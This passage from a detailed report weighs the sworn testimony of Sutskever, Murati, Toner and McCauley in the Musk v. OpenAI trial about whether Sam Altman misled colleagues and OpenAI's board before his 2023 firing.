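Sutskever has testified about the Altman memo at least twice. He stood by its central charge both times, but he also admitted that he had not spoken to several people who could have confirmed or corrected it.

### The deposition and the trial

At the deposition on 1 October 2025, Steven Molo questioned Sutskever for Musk and Sarah Eddy questioned him for OpenAI. Microsoft, also a defendant, had a lawyer in the room. Sutskever, who was only a witness, was represented by Simona Agnolucci. She argued with Molo so persistently that at one point the court reporter said she could not record them.

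The public transcript contains only excerpts. The deposition ran to at least 353 pages, but the widely circulated version has fewer than 30 of them and skips from page 169 to page 300. It includes nearly all of Eddy's questions about the memo's sources, but omits the earlier part where Molo took Sutskever through the section on safety review and Murati's written review of Altman. The excerpts are therefore much stronger evidence of what Sutskever had failed to check than of what he had seen himself.

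Sutskever testified in person in Oakland for about an hour on 11 May 2026, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Because he owned a stake in OpenAI, Musk's lawyers asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to let them treat him as a hostile witness, meaning one who can be asked leading questions by the side that called him. She refused but gave both sides extra leeway because of his "unique position". No official transcript of his trial testimony seems to be freely available, so this report relies on journalists' accounts of it.

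### What he stood by

At the deposition, Molo read out the memo's opening charge, that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying, and asked whether that had clearly been Sutskever's view at the time. Sutskever said it had. He also testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination."

Those answers establish what Sutskever believed in 2023, and at the trial he explained why it had mattered. He said Altman's behavior had contributed to an environment "not conducive" to OpenAI's goals, including building artificial general intelligence safely, according to AP's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). WIRED reports that he said he supported the firing because no grand goal can be reached in an "environment where executives don't have the correct information."

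He was talking there about executives. Directors who depend on misinformed executives will probably be misinformed too, so the complaint gave the board good reason to worry. But in the testimony that has been published or reported, Sutskever does not describe Altman telling the board something false. As a director who attended board meetings, he could have given first-hand evidence of that. Either nobody asked him, the answers are in the missing pages, or he had little to offer.

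Sutskever told Eddy that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, though he objected to the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible. He had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and board departures in 2023 produced that majority.

Sutskever told the jury that he had also discussed removing Altman with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Those discussions make it harder to count the two as independent witnesses, as does the fact that Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in his memo. He thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors. If she did read it, the only colleague who could have caught a mistake was the one who had provided the material.

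Sutskever's testimony gives less support to the idea that he belonged to a faction with Toner. He said he had not dealt with her or McCauley often in 2023. In October, Toner published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. A few weeks after the article, he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

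### A year of gathering evidence, or a year of thinking?

At the deposition, Sutskever described considering Altman's removal for a year, followed by a request for screenshots. Reuters instead reported a year spent gathering evidence, which would suggest a long and fairly systematic investigation or, to someone on Altman's side, a long campaign.

Other courtroom reporters gave accounts closer to the deposition. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever said he had been "thinking about concerns" with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026), published the day he testified, also describes him as thinking about concerns. Even the Reuters story later says that he had been thinking about taking action for at least a year and had prepared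 the document at the board's request.

Reuters most likely combined two true statements, that Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for a year and that he had gathered evidence. He may well have kept some material from earlier in the year, and without a transcript nobody can rule out that he told the jury so. But the section on safety review cannot have taken a year to prepare, because it concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced only on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the firing.

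The shorter timetable also fits better with how little checking Sutskever did, since a year spent building a case would have given him plenty of time to talk to the people involved.

### The people he did not ask

Eddy went through the memo and asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about the opinion that Altman had allegedly misrepresented to Murati. He also had not asked Lightcap about Y Combinator, Brockman about Stripe, or Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, about the alleged retaliation against Murati.

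Asked why he had not checked with Brockman, Sutskever said that it hadn't occurred to him, and he gave the same answer about the others. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the public excerpts, he does not cite a need for secrecy, although a question to Brockman might have reached Altman within the hour.

Sutskever testified that he had never discussed with the independent directors whether to follow up with the people the memo suggested talking to. Secrecy could not explain this, since those directors already knew everything. He did not know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. The directors could have made inquiries without telling him. But he was one of the four people who voted, and when he did so he knew of no check on his own evidence.

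Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that the directors relied in part on the memo when they voted 4–0 to fire Altman.

### "An invitation for further investigation"

Sutskever made his best-known concession when Eddy asked about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. He did not know whether the model had gone through the deployment safety board. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, Sutskever said he now realized he had not known this in 2023 either, though he had thought he did, through second-hand knowledge.

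Eddy then asked whether Sutskever had since learned facts that changed his view. He said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". When she asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he avoided answering yes or no. He said such knowledge can be very useful, but it is "an invitation for further investigation".

People who think the board wronged Altman can fairly quote this exchange as an admission that Sutskever had not done enough work on the memo, but not that the memo was wrong. Altman's critics would be stretching Sutskever's "no" if they read it as reaffirming all 52 pages, because he was answering a question about new facts during a discussion of one episode.

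Sutskever's concession about GPT-4 Turbo also doesn't refute the memo's allegation that Altman misrepresented to Murati what Kwon thought about safety review. Altman could have done that whether or not the model was reviewed, and whatever he thought of reviewing it. Settling the point would require comparing what Altman told Murati with what Kwon had told Altman. Murati's screenshots might show what Altman told her, but Sutskever had never tried to learn from Kwon what Kwon had told Altman.

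Sutskever criticized the process more than the charge against Altman. At the deposition, he said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". At the trial, he also criticized "legal advice that wasn't very good", WIRED reported. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told the same jury that the firing was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candor. Nadella was protecting a $13 billion investment, so his irritation is not surprising. Sutskever's criticism is more persuasive because it also applies to him. He had been at OpenAI from the beginning, had thought about the decision for longer than any other board member is known to have, and could have asked the others for another week.

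### From Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever

The memo's claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors" shows what second-hand evidence can do to a story. It reached the directors by this route:

1. Something happened at Y Combinator before Altman left in 2019.
2. Lightcap heard about it or saw some of it, and told Murati.
3. Murati told Sutskever what Lightcap had said.
4. Sutskever wrote it down without speaking to Lightcap.

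When Eddy suggested that the claim was based on Murati's conversation with Lightcap, Sutskever said it was based on his own conversation with Murati. This more precise answer weakens the claim, because he could vouch only for what Murati had told him. Lightcap had worked for a Y Combinator fund before joining OpenAI, so he may have known a good deal. But he had moved to OpenAI by 2018, before Altman left Y Combinator, and it is unclear from the public testimony whether he was describing what he had seen or what former colleagues had told him. Sutskever could have asked Lightcap, who was OpenAI's chief operating officer in 2023.

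Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator and chose Altman to run it, gave a different account in a May 2024 Twitter post, saying that nobody had fired Altman. Graham wrote that when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm with Altman as chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, told Altman that Y Combinator should find someone else to run it if he was going to work at OpenAI full-time. Altman agreed. Graham said he and Livingston would have been equally happy if Altman had chosen to stay at Y Combinator.

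The Washington Post reported in the week of the 2023 firing that Graham had flown from Britain to San Francisco to tell Altman to leave, and that colleagues had complained that Altman put his own interests and projects ahead of the firm. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation reported that distrust among the partners had contributed to his exit. Graham again denied it.

Despite the argument over the word "fired," all the accounts say that the people behind Y Combinator told Altman he could not carry on as he was, partly because of his commitments elsewhere. They disagree about whether he had also lost his colleagues' trust. Graham was there, which counts for a lot, but he is also an old friend and patron of Altman's, and the reporters relied largely on unnamed sources. "Pushed out" is defensible on this evidence. Sutskever had the least support for the phrase "for similar behaviors," which was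 the part that mattered to the directors because it presented Altman's departure as an earlier instance of the pattern.

Even if the memo's description of Y Combinator had been fully accurate, the directors would have learned little from it about Altman's candor, because it covers chaos and rivalry and does not mention lying.

### Why he changed sides

Fortune (2023) reported that on 20 November 2023, the day he signed the employees' letter, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had "never intended to harm OpenAI". By signing the letter, he in effect threatened to quit his job unless the directors, including himself, resigned from the board.

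At his deposition, Sutskever said that he had withdrawn his support for the firing "[b]ecause I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", according to the unsealed pages quoted in Heath (2026), *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*. He gave the same reason at the trial, where AP reported that he said the company "would have been destroyed" had he not backed Altman's return and called his decision a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt. Many people had taken his reversal as a sign that he no longer believed the charge.

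The rest of his testimony makes this believable. He had badly misjudged the staff. He denied Hagey's account that he had expected employees to cheer, but said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He then attended a meeting where executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this was inconsistent with the mission. He recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission, though in blunter words. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no. He was also very unhappy about a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic.

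Sutskever had therefore disagreed with the other directors over how much damage the company should suffer to keep Altman out. He could believe that Altman lied and still think that removing him had become too damaging. His public apology fits this reading, since it expressed regret for taking part in the board's actions but did not say that Altman had been honest. The letter he signed objected to the process, and in 2025 and 2026 he was still criticizing the process while standing by his account of Altman.

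His reversal still weakens the board's case somewhat. If Sutskever had thought in November 2023 that Altman's dishonesty made him dangerous in charge of a powerful technology, one might have expected him to accept more damage to keep Altman out. He evidently considered OpenAI's survival more important. By 2025 he also seemed to expect less of anyone in Altman's position. He told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of artificial general intelligence will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that picking that person will be a lot like "choosing between different politicians". When Molo asked why he had left OpenAI in 2024, he did not mention Altman and said that he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

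### Seven billion dollars and an unpaid bill

Sutskever had a large financial stake in OpenAI throughout. During the crisis, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that buying out the employees' equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Heath took the $4 billion difference to be the value of Sutskever's stake.

At the deposition, Sutskever agreed that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left, but on Agnolucci's instructions he would not give a figure. He later called an order to disclose more "clearly erroneous" and an invasion of his constitutional right to financial privacy. Musk's side asked for contempt proceedings, CTech reported. Hixson, the magistrate judge, declined because his order had set no firm deadline, but he told Sutskever to complete the deposition, according to the same report. The jury eventually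 heard that the interest was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the following May, according to Reuters.

Molo also asked who was paying for Sutskever's lawyers. Agnolucci first told him not to answer, then withdrew her objection. Sutskever said he was not sure and had received no bills, but thought it was probably OpenAI "[b]ecause I don't know who else it would be". He testified that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that he had not discussed the lawsuit or the deposition with anyone there. If he was right about the payments, they would not be sinister, since companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and officers, but they would give him one more reason not to hurt the defendant.

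Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and to remove Altman and Brockman. Sutskever had $7 billion in OpenAI shares, a strong reason to want the company to do well, and could have lost a fortune if Musk had won. He still confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying, which makes his confirmation more credible than the same words from Musk or an Anthropic shareholder. He also had some reason to want OpenAI to do badly. Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded after leaving OpenAI, competes with it, and an OpenAI lawyer said at the trial that he has been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing.

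His concessions, by contrast, should be treated more skeptically, because they helped the company he partly owned. The specific ones are still credible. Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon would know if he had in fact questioned them, and it is embarrassing to admit that it never occurred to him to check his work. His opinions about the process, such as "rushed" and "inexperienced", are easier to slant. They suit both OpenAI and his own wish to explain why he helped fire its chief executive and then bring him back.

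Money could also have influenced Sutskever's decision to change sides. Molo asked whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his equity, and he said he had not. The public excerpts contain no answer about the Monday, when the employees' letter came and the threat to the company was much greater. However, when he signed on the Thursday to dismiss Altman, he held shares worth billions in a company that the removal might damage, so money had not guided that decision, even if it influenced him later in the week.

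## What did Murati report, and does her testimony bear it out?

Murati supplied most of the screenshots in the Altman memo, so much of it depends on her reliability. Unlike Sutskever, she could often say first-hand what Altman had told her. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and came to run much of its day-to-day business, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Fortune (2024) cited when she left. Under oath, she confirmed her main complaints about Altman, including that he had made a specific false statement about a safety review. But within days of his dismissal she was working to bring him back, and in the testimony reporters have described, she does not say that he misled the directors.

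### What she told Altman in 2022

On 30 September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, Murati wrote a list of complaints about how Altman ran the company and apparently gave it to him directly. According to Field, who described the list from the trial record, she wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals" was producing "chaos and churn". She wrote that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast because priorities and staff kept changing under pressure. She asked Altman to bring his worries to her, since she did not want to "find out from others".

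Murati also objected to Altman's attitude to revenue. She wrote that the company's top goal was to make $100 million and that he thought "it didn't matter how we got to this number". He may have had a reason for the pressure that does not appear in the quoted parts of her list. Heath quotes a filing in which Musk's lawyers said Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion.

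One passage comes close to a complaint about candor. Murati wrote that Altman often gave her conflicting messages, saying both that OpenAI was too slow or somebody was failing and that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. Such mixed messages would be maddening to work with, but a chief executive who admits that he may be wrong is not deceiving anyone. Her remedy was for him to "get informed", ask her when he was unsure, and hold in-depth reviews until he understood the situation.

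In the parts Field quotes, Murati does not accuse Altman of lying. She may have softened her criticism because he was going to read it, or she may not have thought of him as a liar at that point. The list's date is still useful because she wrote it almost 14 months before the dismissal, when she had no firing to justify and no competing company to promote.

Sutskever later included a written review of Altman by Murati in his memo, in the section alleging that Altman had subtly retaliated against her. It is unclear whether this review was the 2022 list. Hagey reported that after Murati criticized Altman, he brought Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, to their one-on-one meetings for weeks, until Murati told him she did not intend to take her feedback to the board. If Hagey's account is right, it bears more directly on the board's charge than most of what Murati supplied, because it suggests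 that Altman discouraged a senior executive from informing the directors. But having someone from human resources present is also fairly normal when two executives are in conflict, and Altman's purpose is hard to judge without Yoon's account.

### Who approached whom?

When the New York Times reported in March 2024 that Murati had taken her concerns about Altman to the board, she wrote to staff the same day that she had never gone to the board with feedback about him. She said that individual directors had come to her, that she had answered their questions, and that Altman already knew everything she told them. She also called the old board's actions perplexing. Two years later she gave Farrow and Marantz a similar account, saying that "[t]he board sought feedback, and I shared what I was seeing". She told them that everything she had shared was accurate and that she stood behind it.

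Murati's version fits Toner's testimony that the process began when Sutskever, not Murati, got in touch. But it leaves out what she gave Sutskever. He had discussed removing Altman with her for a long time, and he got most or all of his screenshots from her. Because he was a director, giving him screenshots about Altman's alleged lies meant informing a member of the board, whoever started the conversation. Murati may have thought of him as a colleague and not known where the screenshots would end up. That is harder to believe if she also saw the finished memo, as Sutskever thought likely.

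Murati's claim that Altman already knew all her feedback is plausible for her complaints about panic and changing priorities, which she had given him in writing. It is less certain for the rest. For example, the public evidence does not show whether he knew that she had checked one of his statements with Kwon and kept the reply.

Murati's reply understated her part in the firing, although she had no vote and could truthfully say that she had not fired anyone. According to Field, Toner testified that the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the directors' own, and that the directors' conversations with Murati were "a significant factor" in the decision. Toner has an interest in spreading responsibility for a decision that led to her losing her board seat, but Sutskever's testimony about the screenshots supports her on this point.

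### What Altman said about GPT-4 Turbo

Outsiders can best check the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. OpenAI was supposed to put each model through its review panel, the deployment safety board, before release. The reviews were not very rigorous. Robertson and Lopatto report that Toner testified there was no clear-cut way to test a model for safety and that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. But the panel let people other than a product's sponsors object before the product was released.

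Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that the new model did not need to go through the panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Farrow and Marantz, who read the Altman memo, report more specifically that Altman cited Kwon, the general counsel. When Murati asked Kwon about it on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression".

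Under oath, Murati called this a "misalignment" between the two men and said she had confirmed their accounts "were not the same thing". To be safe, she said, she made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the panel's review. She answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth when he made the statement to her.

Murati had asked Kwon in writing, and Sutskever's memo included Kwon's answer. Sutskever's deposition made this evidence look weaker than it is, because he admitted to Sarah Eddy, who was questioning him for OpenAI, that he had never spoken to Kwon. That made it easy to conclude that nobody had checked the story. McCauley agreed in her own deposition that Altman's misrepresentation about GPT-4 Turbo was one of the reasons for the firing, and added that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect", according to Heath. So they had Kwon's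 own words, written at the time, and did not have to rely on Sutskever's heading about lying.

### Was it a lie?

Murati heard Altman's statement herself, and Kwon's message contradicts it. Another lawyer could still have told Altman that the model was exempt, although none has come forward publicly, and Murati evidently thought that Kwon was the person to ask. Kwon joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 but was chief strategy officer by the week of the firing. If he had already changed jobs when Altman spoke to Murati, the advice might have come from someone else in the legal department. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Eddy asks Sutskever whether he is sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever says he does not remember Kwon's title.

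What Altman believed is harder to establish. Kwon wrote of an "impression", a word that could describe a misunderstanding. Lawyers often give qualified answers, so Altman could have heard that a minor upgrade might not need a full review and repeated it as a decision. Murati's "No" does not rule this out. She had not heard what Kwon told Altman, so she could testify only that the statement was untrue as far as she knew.

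The claim was also easy to check, since one message to Kwon exposed it, and that makes a calculated lie somewhat less likely. This helps Altman less if Murati was right about his habits, because someone who routinely says whatever will get him through a conversation will make claims that two colleagues can disprove by comparing notes.

A record of the conversation between Altman and Kwon could settle the matter, but none seems to be public, and neither man appears to have published a detailed account. An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal", a reply that does not deny that Altman made the statement or that it was wrong. Kwon still works for OpenAI, so the company could easily have offered an innocent explanation from him if he had one.

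The reply has some merit because the panel reviewed the model and nobody has pointed to any harm. But the panel reviewed it because Murati did not take Altman's word. If she had, the model might have been released without a review. A director responsible for overseeing safety would reasonably want to know that the chief executive had given wrong information about whether a review was required, even if a deputy caught the mistake.

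### Why it is not a case of misleading the board

Altman made the statement to Murati, who was not a director. No public evidence shows that he told the board GPT-4 Turbo was exempt, or falsely told it that the model had passed a review. The directors might have objected to his silence if OpenAI had released the model without the panel's approval, but according to Murati that did not happen. The episode therefore does not meet the first part of the test for misleading a board, however likely it is that he lied to her.

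Altman's false statement to Murati does bear on how far the directors could trust him. They relied on him and his executives to tell them whether models had gone through safety review. If Murati had believed him and a director had then asked her about GPT-4 Turbo, she would have repeated the false statement in good faith. The directors also believed that Altman had earlier given them wrong information about safety approvals for GPT-4, so his statement to Murati looked to them like a repeat. Any case that he misled the board has to rest mainly on that earlier episode, because he was speaking to the board then.

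In his heading, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati. Murati did hear the statement, but the evidence doesn't establish that Altman knew it was false.

### "Completely management related"

On 6 May 2026, jurors watched excerpts from a video deposition Murati gave in 2025. A lawyer asked whether, by the fall of 2023, she had perceived Altman as not being candid, truthful or honest with her. "Not always," she said, according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The question's negative wording makes her answer ambiguous, but courtroom reporters took it to mean that he was not always truthful. She answered "yes" when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against one another.

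Murati's fullest description of the problem comes from Reuters, as quoted on the website Lenz. She said that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was creating chaos and was at times deceptive with her and others. Bloomberg Government reported that she had accused Musk of "creating chaos", but this is almost certainly a slip, because Musk left OpenAI's board in early 2018, around the time Murati arrived, and she had complained to Altman about chaos in 2022.

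Murati's testimony closely matches the three accusations at the top of Sutskever's memo, as expected given how much of his material came from her. But her account is sworn and firsthand, so the complaints about how Altman treated her no longer depend on Sutskever's retelling.

Murati also testified that her criticism was "completely management related". She said she had "an incredibly hard job to do" in a complex organization and had wanted Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her ability to do it. Altman's side can use this to argue that she was describing a difficult boss, whereas the directors accused him of a lack of candor.

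The two parts of her testimony are compatible. Telling a deputy that the lawyers have cleared a product when they have not is a management problem, and it is also dishonest if the speaker knows it is false. She may have been denying that she had another motive, such as a dispute over the mission or a wish for his job. But she was complaining about how Altman ran the company, so the directors had to rely on their own experience to extend the complaint to how he dealt with them.

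Some evidence suggests that Murati's worries went beyond management. *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites an article in The Atlantic by the journalist Karen Hao, who reported that Murati said in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This would be a judgment about whether Altman was fit for the most important part of his job. The remark is second-hand, unlike her testimony, but if she made it, "completely management related" was too mild a description of what she thought at the time.

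Murati said that the problems continued after Altman returned. According to Robertson and Lopatto, she testified that he was slow to make decisions, avoided some controversial ones, and told people what they wanted to hear. She criticized his leadership both before he was fired and after he returned, which makes her more consistent than her behavior during the week of the firing might suggest. She stayed at the company until the autumn of 2024.

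### Working for his return

When the directors made Murati interim chief executive, they seem to have expected her to help defend their decision to fire Altman, since her complaints had helped persuade them. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done, and did not see, "either willfully or not", that she would have to play a large part in legitimizing it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and didn't realize that she would help determine them. She called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive".

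Murati was "passive" in that she did little for the directors, but she was very active on Altman's side. Field counted 78 text messages between her and Altman in the 14 hours from early evening on Sunday 19 November to Monday morning. Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. Altman also told her that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to an arrangement, but that he and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had rejected it and wanted to prepare a "plan b".

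At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." The exchange came out at the trial, Fortune reported. Altman asked to join the meeting, but Murati told him that the directors did not want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive, whom she called "rando twitch guy", in place that night, and that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

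Altman also asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was hostile to the directors by then, so her summary of their views may have been unfair. But it suggests they had told her of a deeper distrust of Altman than their public statements conveyed.

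Her messages to Microsoft were consistent with this. She told Nadella that she was not putting her name on what appears to have been the board's Sunday statement, in which the directors accused Altman of a lack of transparency. Early on Monday she wrote to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign". When he asked, "For real this time?", she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk).

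The texts and Murati's place at the top of the list suggest that she signed the letter willingly, although Farrow and Marantz wrote that even she "eventually" signed, which makes her sound reluctant. She also had a personal interest in the letter, since the signatories complained that the board had replaced her "against the best interests of the company".

She may also have been under pressure. Someone who knew of the conversation told Farrow and Marantz that Altman had warned Murati his allies were "going all out" to find damaging material about her and the others who had turned on him. Altman told the reporters he did not recall the exchange. If it took place, she had reason to fear for her own position. But this account comes from one unnamed person, and Murati has given a different explanation.

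Murati testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" after the firing, and that the directors had not followed a process people could trust or been transparent about it. In June 2026 she told a Bloomberg technology conference in San Francisco that the company would probably have "imploded" if Altman had not returned, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026). A Chinese account of the same event, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), adds that she said she had been very clear at every point that she needed to provide continuity and get the team working again. That is roughly the opposite of Toner's description of her as waiting to see which way the wind blew.

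The company was in danger because nearly all the staff were threatening to leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Part of the danger came from the lack of an explanation for Altman's firing, and Murati was one of the few people who could have provided one. She could have told employees that she had raised concerns about Altman's honesty and still wanted him back. They added their names below hers on a letter without knowing that she had helped to build the case against him.

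### Does changing sides weaken her evidence?

Murati does not appear to have withdrawn what she told the directors. In the texts that Field quotes, she tells Altman that the board has explained why he can't be chief executive, but doesn't say whether she thinks the reasons are false. She later repeated her main complaints under oath and told journalists that she stood by all of them. She could have believed both that Altman lied to her and that firing him without an explanation would wreck the company.

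Murati knew about GPT-4 Turbo and had seen more of Altman at work than the independent directors had, yet she tried to reinstate him within two days of his removal and then worked for him for almost another year. She was acting in an emergency and weighing the consequences of removing him, but her conduct still weakens the claim that anyone who had seen the evidence would have found his dishonesty intolerable and wanted him gone.

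It also raises questions about how open Murati was. She told staff in 2024 that the board's actions perplexed her, but on the night of 20 November 2023 she had written to Altman that the directors had gone through all their reasons with her. She could have understood the reasons and still found the decision baffling, but many readers would have taken her to mean that she did not know why the board had acted. Field concluded that the documents she left behind "mostly confuse her own story".

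OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on long-term safety. Farrow and Marantz also report that when Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained to Murati that he was not getting it, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that the team was short of computing power. If the account is right, Murati was willing to leave a misleading promise uncorrected when it suited the company.

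This does little to weaken the allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, because her word is not the only evidence for it. Kwon wrote his message before the firing and before Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab, which competes with OpenAI and gives her a reason to welcome bad publicity for Altman. Her other reports call for more caution. Lightcap told her the story about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, and no public document supports her claim that Altman set Daniela Amodei against her. Judging by the available texts and testimony, her account of what Altman said to her is credible, but her account of what she then did with that information is less reliable.

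## What were the directors themselves told or not told?

Unlike Murati, Toner and McCauley could testify to what Altman told the board, and they did so in video depositions that jurors watched in the second week of the trial. They described a series of occasions, starting about a year before the firing, on which they believed Altman had given the directors false information or withheld information from them. D'Angelo does not seem to have testified publicly about Altman's candor. He would be a valuable witness because he uncovered one of these episodes, Altman tried to remove him from the board in another, and he is the only independent director who continued to serve with Altman after the firing.

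In testimony excerpts that Heath published, a lawyer described six incidents to McCauley and asked whether each had helped lead to the firing. She said yes to all six. One was Altman's misstatement to Murati about GPT-4 Turbo. Another was his slowness to add an AI safety expert to the board, which has little to do with honesty. The other four concerned what he told or didn't tell directors. The lawyer supplied the wording, so McCauley's answers are better evidence of what influenced the directors than of exactly what Altman said.

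### Three features and one approval

In a December 2022 meeting, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documentation and, according to Farrow and Marantz, learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. Hagey's account, as summarized in thezvi's *OpenAI #12*, which is sympathetic to the board, also implies two unapproved features. It says Altman claimed approval for three features when only one had it. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the "three enhancements" was a factor in his firing.

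This is the best-supported false statement to the board. Altman made it to the directors themselves, and Toner checked it against documents rather than another executive's memory. It was also material, because overseeing safety was part of the directors' job and they could still have acted before the release. However, the documents do not appear to be public, and outsiders have only the directors' account of what he said.

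It is less clear whether Altman knew that two approvals were missing. He may have repeated what his staff told him, or assumed that features still under review would pass. Lopatto reported that he said at the trial that he felt "badly for the misunderstandings" with the board, a general answer that is consistent with an honest mistake here. Being wrong about two of the three approvals while giving an assurance about safety is careless at best, but the public evidence does not establish that he lied.

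### The release in India

As McCauley left the same meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of an OpenAI product there without completing a required safety review. Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings with the board.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft released. Farrow and Marantz call it an early version of ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, told the jury it was a version of GPT-4, which Microsoft deployed through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. Campbell's version is probably right, because the question McCauley answered in her deposition also refers to a GPT-4 test. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports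 that Altman had wrongly cited legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before a launch in India. That account combines two episodes about a year apart, which McCauley's deposition treats separately.

If Altman knew about the release, his silence is harder to excuse than an ordinary omission. He had chosen to tell the directors about safety approvals for GPT-4, and they would naturally have taken this to mean that the review process was working. The Delaware Supreme Court held in the First Niles case that a board which describes events even partly must do so fairly, and that rule fits well here.

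Microsoft made the release, and the accounts of the meeting don't record when Altman learned of it. He probably knew by then, because an OpenAI employee already did, and a chief executive briefing his board on safety arguably should have known. But without proof that he knew, the evidence supports a charge of poor reporting better than one of deliberate concealment.

The release does not seem to have done much harm. Campbell said that the model did not pose a huge risk, and that she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful systems. The directors had good reason to care about those precedents, because they could not test models themselves and needed to know whether the people who did could delay a release. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, agreed that a chief executive who withheld such information would be "a big problem". Musk was paying him $1,500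 an hour, and he was answering hypothetical questions based on facts Musk's lawyer had chosen.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT within the previous month without telling the directors in advance. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter, and Field reports that Zilis, then also a director, said the entire board had voiced "extreme concern". According to EA Crux Project's *Helen Toner*, OpenAI has replied that it released ChatGPT as a research project built on a model that had been available for eight months. Altman may honestly have thought the launch too minor to report, so his silence is weak evidence that he misled the board.

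### Who owned the Startup Fund?

The OpenAI Startup Fund invested in young companies, and OpenAI contributed engineering expertise and staff time to them. Toner testified that founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to find out. In the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

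The directors had first worried that the fund might enrich other people at the expense of OpenAI's investors. Their second worry was that Altman sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, which Toner defined as one with no financial interest in OpenAI, without disclosing his stake in a fund that benefited from OpenAI's work. In her 2024 podcast interview, which *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* quotes at length, she said that he was "constantly" claiming to be independent. If so, his silence about the fund made those claims misleading.

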